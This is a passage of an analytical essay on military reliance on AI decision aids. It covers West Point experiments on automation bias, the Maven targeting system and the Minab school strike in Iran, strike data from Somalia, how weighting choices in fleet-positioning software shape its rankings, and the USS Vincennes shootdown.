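Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the original 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

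The researchers had reasons to expect either result. Cadets might defer to software because they expect to fight at great speed and know their own limits. But they also study AI and expect to use it when lives depend on it, so they might be more careful than other people their age.

The cadets changed fewer answers than the public. The rates were 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public in the paper's summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its discussion, and the paper does not explain the difference. The cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the adviser. In the discussion's figures, they changed 8.5 per cent of their answers for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in training, whereas the public's rates were almost identical (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made no significant difference to the cadets.

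Kahn and colleagues measured over-reliance and aversion using the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
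| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The table gives two pairs of percentages for following wrong advice because the researchers divided by different totals. The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. The estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent cover only trials with wrong advice. About half the advice was wrong, so these estimates should be roughly double the first pair. The unadjusted shares are 7.8 per cent (20 of about 258) and 18.0 per cent (143 of about 796). The estimates differ slightly from these because the model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The larger figures are more relevant to a commander who wants to know what happens after the software has made a mistake.

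The difference between the groups is fairly certain, because the margins of error don't overlap. They run from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. The reason for the difference is much less clear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain it, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. In their model, neither knowledge and experience of AI nor practice scores significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. Being at West Point did, but cadets differ from the public in more than their lessons about AI. The academy selects its students, and those who volunteered for the survey may have taken more care over it than a paid panel would. The cadets also answered three years later than the public, who came from nine countries and had probably used AI much less.

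The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence, because the researchers did not test cadets before and after training or compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", although he thought it showed a way forward. Older officers who learned the job before these systems arrived might behave more like the public, or be more stubborn than either group.

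### What the aversion figure counts

For the 44 to 45 per cent figure, Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following the advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it seems to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. The figure therefore doesn't show that people rejected good advice nearly half the time, which would have been strong support for the view that people reject machines too readily.

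The researchers write that they included only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are too large for that. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials included it. Advice that is right half the time at random will contradict half of the first answers, however good those answers are. The AI should therefore have contradicted the cadets in about 262 trials, but the paper counts 516.

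The aversion count supports the same conclusion. The AI's advice was correct in about 258 of the 516 trials. Even if the cadets had identified the aircraft by tossing a coin, correct advice would have contradicted them only about 129 times. The researchers recorded 229 cases of aversion, so the cadet and the algorithm must have agreed in at least 100 or so of them.

One can roughly estimate what remains without those cases. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice, 77 per cent were right, so right advice agreed with the cadets in about 199 trials and contradicted them in about 59. If nobody abandoned a right answer after the AI confirmed it, cadets rejected right advice in about 30 of those 59 trials. Their actual accuracy may have been different, because they now had a time limit and the aircraft were partly hidden, but they also had more experience of the task.

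| Assumed accuracy of cadets' first answers | Trials in which right advice contradicted them | Good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90 | 61 (68%) |
| 77% | 59 | 30 (51%) |
| 85% | 39 | 10 (26%) |

These estimates come from published totals and could shift considerably with chance variation in how often the advice was right, but they still change the interpretation. Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was far more common than automation bias, by 229 cases to 20. Under the middle assumption, the count is closer to 30 to 20. When advice contradicted the cadets, they accepted it about half the time if it was right (29 of 59) and about a tenth of the time if it was wrong (20 of 199). They were fairly good at telling which advice deserved a change of mind, at every level of accuracy in the table.

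The recount may also change the comparison with the public. The researchers had predicted that cadets would show less aversion, but concluded that they did not because the two groups' figures were nearly identical. Subtraction shows that both groups changed to the right answer in about a tenth of the trials with right advice. If the cadets were still better at the task than the public, they had fewer wrong answers to correct, and so corrected a larger share of them. The prediction may therefore have been right, but confirming it would require the answers from each trial.

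Some cadets rejected good advice, but they were about as reluctant to change their answers for a human analyst, so this doesn't show that they distrusted the algorithm in particular. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. The algorithm's record also didn't warrant following it, because its advice was correct only by chance, like that of the robot in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues. A cadet who could not look at the aircraft again would have done best by ignoring the advice. The cadets could not have known this, and half the time the researchers had told them that the adviser was extensively tested.

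The order of events may also have encouraged the cadets to keep their first answer. They gave an answer, saw the advice, and then saw their own answer again before making a final choice. A commander usually sees the software's nomination before forming any view of the target, and so has no earlier judgement to defend. The order can't fully explain the result, because Holbrook and colleagues also asked for an answer first, and most of their participants still changed it when the robot disagreed. But those participants had seen each picture for a fraction of a second, while the cadets had up to ten seconds and a set of features to look for. People are probably more likely to keep their own judgement when they have some grounds for it.

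Neither aircraft experiment could detect errors of omission, because participants had no chance to miss something the adviser had failed to mention. Those who received no recommendation gave one answer and moved on. The experiments were also short. The typical cadet finished in 12 minutes, too little time to get used to a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. People who rarely defer to a new adviser could therefore defer much more often after a year of accurate recommendations.

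### When refusing a strike is an error

The Israeli experiments come closer to the decisions commanders face, because they asked military personnel about strikes that would harm civilians. But approving fewer strikes when a machine recommends them is a mistake only if enough of the refused strikes should have gone ahead.

Minimising expected harm requires more caution when collateral damage is high, whether the recommendation comes from a person or a program. If a wrong strike does three times as much harm as a missed target, following the recommendation reduces expected harm only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. The threshold rises to about 83 per cent at five times the harm and 90 per cent at nine.

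Suppose an officer believes that analysts are right 85 per cent of the time and the software 80 per cent. At three times the harm, the officer approves strikes from both. At five times, the officer approves the analysts' strikes and refuses the software's, and at nine times refuses both. A gap in approvals appears as the stakes rise, even though the officer's opinion of the software hasn't changed. Shereshevsky connects the Israeli result with research suggesting that high stakes make people reluctant to rely on machines, but a small, constant doubt about the software could produce the same result. Asking participants how likely each recommendation was to be right could help distinguish the two explanations. If high stakes cause distrust, participants' estimates for the software should fall relative to those for analysts as the expected collateral damage rises.

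The system's record determines whether the officer's five points of extra doubt are justified. Collateral damage is usually highest in crowded places, where software may well identify objects less accurately than on open ground. An officer who trusts it less there could be better calibrated than one who trusts it equally everywhere. But if the software has matched or outperformed the analysts in comparable cases and the officer knows it, the same doubt is algorithm aversion.

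Approval also depended on factors that had little to do with the quality of the intelligence. The reader of Schneier's blog who cites the paper's tables reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If vengefulness raises approvals, the approval rate for human intelligence is a poor standard for how many strikes people should approve, and approving fewer on a machine's advice isn't necessarily a mistake.

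As Shereshevsky himself points out, the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons. A commander may accept that a warehouse holds rockets and still decide that destroying it isn't worth the lives of the people next door. That decision would be a judgement about the strike and would not show distrust of the software.

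Those who worry about aversion can reply that restraint can also lead to deaths, since the rockets in the warehouse may kill people that night if the commander refuses to strike it. This reply is strong when delay is impossible and the software has a good record. It is weaker when the commander can send a drone for another look, because waiting then does little harm. An experiment that records only whether someone approves a strike doesn't distinguish a refusal from a request for more information.

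Aversion is most clearly dangerous when the software advises against firing. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew, they argue, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the airliner. An officer who distrusts software in general will disregard its warnings about civilians as well as its proposed targets, so aversion doesn't reliably reduce wrongful deaths. The aircraft experiments included both kinds of advice, but the researchers' aversion count combines them, even though rejecting a correct "friendly" could mean shooting down one's own pilot and rejecting a correct "enemy" might mean losing a target or letting an attacker through.

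To find out whether the Israeli personnel were cautious or mistaken, researchers would have to test people on strikes whose merits were already known and record which ones they refused. Suppose participants refused ten more strikes in every hundred when the advice came from software. If eight of those ten were misidentified homes, their wariness prevented eight wrongful attacks but also let two valid targets go. If eight were rocket stores with nobody living nearby, they gave up eight sound strikes to prevent two bad ones. Whether that was too many would depend on how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed target.

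## The case that speed and selection decide before the commander does

In the experiments on both sides of the argument so far, researchers chose the aircraft or building, and participants only accepted or rejected the advice about it. Such experiments can show how people treat a recommendation, but not what a commander loses when software leaves an option out or when the next recommendation arrives before anyone has finished with the last. Some writers think this selection and speed matter more than individual bias. They argue that even an officer whose trust is perfectly calibrated can end up approving strikes that a slower process would have stopped.

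### Options that never reach the screen

The argument about selection takes its name from *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026). Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a way of working in which software determines which options reach a commander. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which an officer sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the officer never sees the other targets.

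Suppose software searches a month of footage for ways to stop the rocket fire from the warehouse described earlier. It finds that aircraft could bomb the warehouse or hit the lorries on an empty road outside the town. It ranks the two options by their chance of success and displays only the higher-ranked one. The commander sees the warehouse, a confidence score of 90 per cent and an estimate of four civilian deaths. Both numbers may be accurate, and the commander may reasonably decide that stopping the rockets justifies the strike, without learning about the road. The First Additional Protocol requires an attacker who can choose between objectives of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least, but the commander can't make that comparison after seeing only one option.

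Calibrated trust doesn't help much here. A commander can learn from experience how often the system's recommendations are right, but that experience doesn't cover the options the system didn't recommend.

Talbert's main example, which he offers as an illustration rather than proof, comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His side's AI system was watching hotel cameras for an opposing player, who left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered. The system gave that camera a low priority and ranked others higher. When another sensor suggested that the player had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the player's uneven walk. The example also suggests that people can catch what the system has ranked too low if the footage still exists and they have both a reason and the time to look at it. An intelligent enemy will try to exploit the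 same weakness. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoys drew strikes away from real forces.

Commanders depended on their staff's selections long before machine learning. But a commander can ask the staff what they left out, and two analysts are unlikely to overlook exactly the same things. A program used across a whole theatre of war may miss the same things everywhere. Whether this makes software worse than a staff depends on what each tends to miss, and Talbert doesn't compare them.

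Talbert's distinction between the triage trap and automation bias is also less sharp than he suggests, because automation bias includes errors of omission. But the flight-simulator students who made those errors had working gauges in front of them, so better habits would have helped. Training an officer to be sceptical will achieve little if the software has removed the evidence from view. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. But showing three options for every target would roughly triple what the commander has to read, and there may not be time for that.

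### Minutes per target

Fifty reviewers who each worked a 12-hour shift and did nothing but check targets would together have 600 hours, or 36,000 minutes, a day.

| | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time per target with 50 reviewers | 36 minutes | 7 minutes 12 seconds |
| Time per target with 10 reviewers | 7 minutes 12 seconds | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| Time per target for one commander working 12 hours | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
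| Reviewers needed for a half-hour check of every target | 42 | 209 |

If an analyst and a lawyer must both examine each target, the times in the first two rows fall by half.

Suppose the system is right 98 times in 100 and a half-hour check catches every mistake. At 1,000 targets a day, 20 are wrong, and the 50 reviewers can catch them all. At 5,000 a day, 100 are wrong, but the reviewers have time to check only 1,200 targets properly. If they choose those at random, they catch about 24 mistakes and miss about 76, even though the software is as accurate and the reviewers are as careful as before.

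The table can mislead if applied to the number of targets a force *strikes* in a day, because planners may have prepared many of them long before. If the 50 reviewers had ten days to examine 1,000 targets, they could spend six hours on each. The important factors are how quickly the staff must finalise the list and whether its information is still current when the attack begins. Reviewers can also improve on random selection by concentrating on cities, or on buildings whose use may have changed.

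### More lawful targets

Speed could change a war even if every target were correctly identified and every review were thorough. Shereshevsky, whose experiments found no automation bias, thinks this is a more profound risk than rubber-stamping. He and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argue that software that produces many more targets erodes restraint.

Their argument builds on the point that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Armed forces sometimes hold back deliberately, but sometimes only because they can't find or process enough targets, and software removes much of that limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If a force struck every target and expected one civilian death for every two strikes, the expected deaths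 would rise from 50 to 9,125 a year. Proportionality would not necessarily forbid any of those strikes, because commanders apply it to each attack separately.

There is also less time to decide against a lawful strike. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that in British targeting a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike might alienate a neighbouring state or a community that supplies intelligence. No fixed rule answers the policy adviser's question, so it is easy to skip when fifty more targets are waiting.

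Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument about restraint is theoretical. Its weakest premise is that the difficulty of finding targets limits how much a force destroys. An air force with bombs for 20 targets will strike 20 whether its analysts have found 30 or 3,000. It might do less harm with the longer list, because it can pick the 20 farthest from any homes. More targets lead to more destruction when the force also has the aircraft, weapons and political will to hit them. Shereshevsky leaves open whether states fighting a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software, or would attack as widely as their human staff allowed.

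He and Shany discuss making the law stricter in response. For instance, the law could presume a software-assisted strike illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such harm only for high-value targets. Shereshevsky sees difficulties with both. Somebody would have to define a high-value target, and a defender might respond to tighter limits by placing more soldiers among civilians.

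### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 in a joint campaign with Israel. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). So a shortage of weapons was not keeping the number of strikes low, at least on that day.

US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to plan the attacks. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme for recognising people and vehicles in drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir replaced it. The system now combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images and surveillance reports, and shows the results to planners and commanders.

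The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven was generating and prioritising targets in the campaign. Summers, citing the Post, writes that Maven was running Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. These reports describe the campaign as a whole and don't establish that Claude suggested any particular target or that commanders followed its suggestions. The total of 1,000 targets also doesn't show how many came from Maven, since US forces had been compiling records of Iranian military sites for years.

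### The school at Minab

One of those records led to a strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school, killing at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in total, while Iranian authorities reported 175.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of what is known about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Many other outlets have repeated their account, so the number of articles that agree does not show how well others have confirmed it. The officials described small failures that accumulated, rather than one catastrophic decision.

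The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that commercial satellite images showed walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image showed a football pitch and playground markings. Some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

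NDTV also relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a seven-year-old image would date from about 2019, when the walls and football pitch were already there. The images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the buildings without making their purpose clear.

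Planners entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI. They also blamed the order to mount an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and cuts to the teams responsible for protecting civilians, which never reviewed the site.

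This account gives some support to each of the three views about reliance. The officials spoke of over-reliance, and the compressed schedule and missing review fit the argument about speed. But people had made the false classification before the war, and a staff working entirely by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. Correcting the record would almost certainly have saved the school. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to find a newer picture, and distrust of the software would have helped only if it had led somebody to question the database too.

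The error would also have passed later checks, because the no-strike list and the collateral damage estimate both work only if someone has identified the site correctly. The optional vetting by intelligence agencies is meant for sites like this one.

Maven's contribution remains unclear. The software may have moved the site up the list, or only passed on a target planners would have chosen anyway. The public also doesn't know whether the people who approved the strike could see how old the images were, or how long they took to decide. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* concludes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

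Palantir has denied responsibility for the gaps in the original intelligence and says there is no evidence its software caused the error, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*. After the strike, the company developed tools that recheck intelligence for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed. Such a tool might have helped at Minab, but only if it could read the analysts' remarks from 2019.

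In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Officials said the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to delay it until after the elections at the earliest. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still under way, and the 30 days would not begin until that changed. The inquiry remained unpublished on 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described the role of AI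 as unresolved.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether software makes wars more or less deadly for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked for a pattern in Somalia, where US special forces received Maven in December 2017. He wrote the analysis for Airwars, which records civilian harm, and published it jointly with The Intercept in November 2026. He simply compared the strikes that Airwars had attributed to US forces in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which one can calculate deaths per 100 strikes.

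| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more frequent strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. One would expect this pattern if faster targeting mainly increased the number of attacks, as Shereshevsky and Shany fear.

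Other changes could have produced the same pattern. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. His administration also allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes. The looser rules were in force for about nine months of the "before" period. Counting those months separately would help, because Maven could not have caused a rise in strikes between March and December 2017.

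The numbers are also small. One strike in seven is about 9 out of 64, and one in five is about 31 out of 153, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The counts also depend on what survivors and local media report, but official figures have problems too. US Africa Command first said that no civilians had died in an April 2018 strike near El Buur, then admitted a year later that the strike had killed a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019).

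The largest obstacle is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody can compare strikes that Maven assisted with those it did not. Bot Mutiny relays The Intercept's own judgement that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role from a large sample is "nigh impossible". Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm is a fair reply to people who claim it did. It doesn't follow that AI increased harm, since the data can't separate Maven's effect from that of the rules.

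Manson's book on Maven, which Shabibi draws on, gives a more direct example of selection. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

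If Barakat's account is right, the software was correct in the narrow sense that there was a vehicle. The commander or his advisers misjudged who was in it, but they only had to make that judgment because the software had detected the vehicle. The same capability would have saved American lives if the vehicle had carried fighters, so the case doesn't show that it would generally be better not to detect such vehicles.

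### Whether the saved time goes into judgement

Officials reply that people still decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI helps his personnel process vast amounts of information quickly, while humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. In NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, says he believes this was true even at Minab, but he does not claim inside knowledge. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

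Supporters of faster processing add that it can give people more time to think. Talbert agrees this is possible and cites US Air Force tests of tools that shortened the targeting process while directing human attention to the right cues. Whether the saved time goes into judgement depends on how many more targets the command takes on.

Suppose the 50 reviewers in the earlier example, who have 36 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, spend 24 minutes gathering information and 12 judging it. If software cuts the gathering to 4 minutes and the number of targets stays at 1,000, they have 32 minutes for judgement, almost three times as long. At 2,250 targets they are back to 12 minutes, and at 5,000 they have just over three, far less than before they had the software. Supporters and critics can therefore both be right about the same program, and a commander who wants more time for judgement has to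 limit the number of targets as well as buy the software.

American policy on autonomous weapons doesn't impose such a limit. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. But it governs weapon systems, and some of its strictest reviews apply to weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. A planning system that recommends a target to a person falls outside those reviews, even if the person has only nine seconds to consider it, though the law of war and the targeting rules still apply to the strike. International negotiators may leave a similar gap. In November 2026 states meeting at the United Nations were deciding whether to begin talks on an autonomous weapons treaty. According to The Intercept, Maven would not be covered because the UN definition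 requires a single system to both select and strike a target.

Witnesses warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is consistent with Admiral Cooper's statement, because a commander can have final authority over every target on a list and still have no time to use it.

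Halving the review staff reduces the time available per target as much as doubling the target list does. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key staff responsible for protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Such an assistant could make up for some of the lost hours if it handles routine searches for the remaining staff, but it can't replace an independent check if it draws on the same outdated records as the system that nominated the target.

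## Fleet positioning, where no answer can be checked in time

Commanders rarely find out whether they positioned a fleet well, whereas after a force bombs a building, someone may later learn what the building was. If an admiral keeps a fleet in a forward position near a strait for six months and nobody attacks the merchant ships there, the fleet may have deterred the enemy, or the enemy may never have planned an attack.

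One quiet deployment gives very little evidence about which explanation is right. Suppose the admiral considers two theories equally likely. Under the first, the forward position cuts the chance of an attack during a deployment from 20 per cent to 10. Under the second, the chance stays at 20. A quiet deployment therefore has a 90 per cent chance of happening under the first theory and an 80 per cent chance under the second, so seeing one should raise the admiral's confidence in the first theory from 50 per cent to only about 53. Reaching 90 per cent would take 19 quiet deployments in a row, or nine and a half years, and the enemy, the ships and the software would all have changed by then.

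Calibrated trust depends on a record of which recommendations were right, so it is hard to acquire when commanders can't check the answers in time. Even a bad outcome doesn't prove that a recommendation was wrong, because an enemy may attack a fleet that is in the best available position.

The enemy also reacts. If ships leave a harbour to guard the strait, an opponent who notices can mine the harbour. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares predicting an enemy's next move with guessing what an opponent will play in rock, paper, scissors. Tossing a fair coin thousands of times makes people surer that it lands heads half the time, but doesn't help them predict the next toss. The paper also retells Herodotus' story of Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians and learned that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the prediction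 proved accurate, but the decision was a disaster because the empire he destroyed was his own.

Even with perfect predictions, the software would have no single right answer to find. Given the same facts, one admiral might prioritize the merchant ships and another the aircraft carrier, without either making a factual mistake.

### How planning software ranks positions

A planning tool typically works in four steps. First, planners enter the aims, the available ships and limits such as fuel. The software then generates possible positions, either by searching through combinations or, in newer tools, by having a language model draft plans. Next, it simulates each plan against several enemy responses. Finally, it scores the results for each aim and combines the scores into a ranking. The software can miss a good position when it generates the options, and simulating the enemy badly can distort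 the results. The ranking also requires someone to decide how much each aim matters.

Thunderforge is an American attempt to build such a tool for the staffs who plan whole campaigns. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded the contract to Scale AI in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the system combines large language models, simulations and "agent-based" war games, in which separate programs play the participants. The unit and the company told Breaking Defense (2025) that it will also automate staff work and help draft plans. It is intended for the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and Defense One (2025) reports that its planned uses include "theater-wide resource allocation".

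The Maritime Executive's *Indo-Pacific Command Gets AI Tools for Wargaming and Operational Planning* (2025) says the tools could help commanders decide how to deploy warships, aircraft and troops. It adds that the biggest advantage may be the mundane one of saving staff time, since collecting and analysing the data for an operation's logistics can take hundreds of hours. Software that only did this work would still leave commanders to choose the positions, and staff could check much of its output against fuel tables and port schedules.

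In May 2025 Bob Stephenson told Defense One (2025) that the Indo-Pacific Command was using online AI tools in its Pacific Sentry exercise for the first time, and that the next phase would add Thunderforge to model and assess courses of action. Completing the exercise helps the command's components earn certification as ready for combat, so it mainly tests the units, and a good result would not show how much the software had contributed. The announcements describe what Thunderforge is meant to do, but they don't explain how it weighs one aim against another in its rankings or state whether its plans have turned out better than a staff's.

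Other tools come with similar promises. Probasco and her co-authors list Wolf Howl, a project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that would let commanders war-game strategies within a chosen time frame or tolerance for risk, and Anticipe, a product from the French company Thales with a built-in war game. Both were available or in progress in 2024, but that doesn't establish that any navy uses them to position ships. Maven was used in the war with Iran, but the reports about it concern targets.

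Probasco and her co-authors also cite a review which found that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. Commanders still use the others to help them think about a campaign. That is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the output for a measurement, which is easy to do when a ranking shows scores to two decimal places.

### Forward or rearward

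Suppose a tool compares two positions for a fleet. The forward position is close to the enemy's coast, where the ships can stop attacks early but would be fighting among fishing boats, merchant ships and airliners. The rearward position keeps them away from that traffic but gives them less control over the strait. The tool scores each position from 0 to 1 on mission and on civilian safety, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results.

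| | Mission | Civilian safety | Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forward** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| **Rearward** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The tool recommends the forward position with the first pair of weights and the rearward position with the second, although nothing about the enemy, the ships or the civilians has changed. The ranking switches when the weight on the mission passes two-thirds, so the recommendation depends partly on a decision about how much danger to civilians the mission justifies. That decision belongs to the commander. If a programmer has set the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and the screen shows only "Forward, 0.65", the commander may approve the recommendation without knowing that the programmer has already made that decision.

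Asking the commander for the weights in advance is only a partial remedy, because a weight has no meaning until somebody defines the scale. Many scoring methods rescale the scores so that the best available option gets 1 on each aim and the worst gets 0. With only these two positions, forward would then score 1 on mission and 0 on safety, and rearward the reverse. Weights of 0.6 for mission and 0.4 for safety would now favour forward by 0.60 to 0.40, although the same weights favoured rearward before the rescaling.

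Adding an option that nobody wants can reverse the order again. Suppose the staff include staying in port, which scores 0 for mission and 1 for civilian safety. After the software stretches the new scores, rearward gets about 0.72, forward 0.60 and port 0.40. An admiral would not expect the case for the rearward position to depend on whether the staff had listed port as an option.

Weighted totals can also hide a compromise that an admiral might prefer because it does fairly well on both aims. A middle position that scored 0.62 on each would total 0.62 under any weights. The better of forward and rearward always totals at least 0.63, so the middle position would never rank first. Weighted totals also cannot represent a firm limit, such as an admiral's refusal to accept any position with a safety score below 0.5. That limit would rule out forward, however much it would help the mission.

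The scores are also uncertain. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, forward leads by 0.03. If its mission score were 0.75 instead of 0.80, rearward would come first. The mission score depends on a guess about what the enemy will do, and it is very unlikely that anyone could estimate it to within 0.05. An honest summary of this example would be that the scores are too close to separate the two positions, and that the choice depends on how the commander values the two aims.

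### What the Vincennes crew saw

A fleet's position also determines which decisions its crews will face later. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew toward the ship. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired, which destroyed the airliner nine miles away and killed all 290 people aboard.

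The ship's Aegis air-defence system had recorded the flight correctly, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that investigators found the crew had misinterpreted the system's data on altitude, speed and bearing. The crew also misremembered the signal from the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers a radar query with a code. Snopes relays the finding that every console showed a Mode III signal and none showed Mode II. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* says people in the control room reported Mode II from early on, with a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

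| | What the system recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing | Descending for a possible attack |
| Speed | Slow for a fighter | As fast as a fighter |
| Transponder | Mode III | Mode II, on a code linked to F-14s |

Military and civilian aircraft both use Mode III, so the signal did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner. The crew misread correct data rather than overruling a machine that had correctly identified the aircraft, so the shootdown is weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

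It was possible to reach the right conclusion from the data. According to the Iran Chamber Society's account, the crew of another American ship, the USS *Sides*, judged the aircraft to be non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired. The *Vincennes* crew's belief that a fighter was coming seems to have shaped how they interpreted later information. They sent seven radio warnings on emergency frequencies and took the lack of reply as a sign of hostility, but they never tried the air traffic control frequencies, where an airliner was most likely to respond.

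The error then reached Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said in his first public statement that the aircraft was diving and outside the normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his statement with the investigation's findings, which showed that the aircraft was climbing and inside the corridor.

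The investigators found no fault in the equipment, but when Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci released their findings, he said the Navy would modify the displays and test Aegis operators psychologically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

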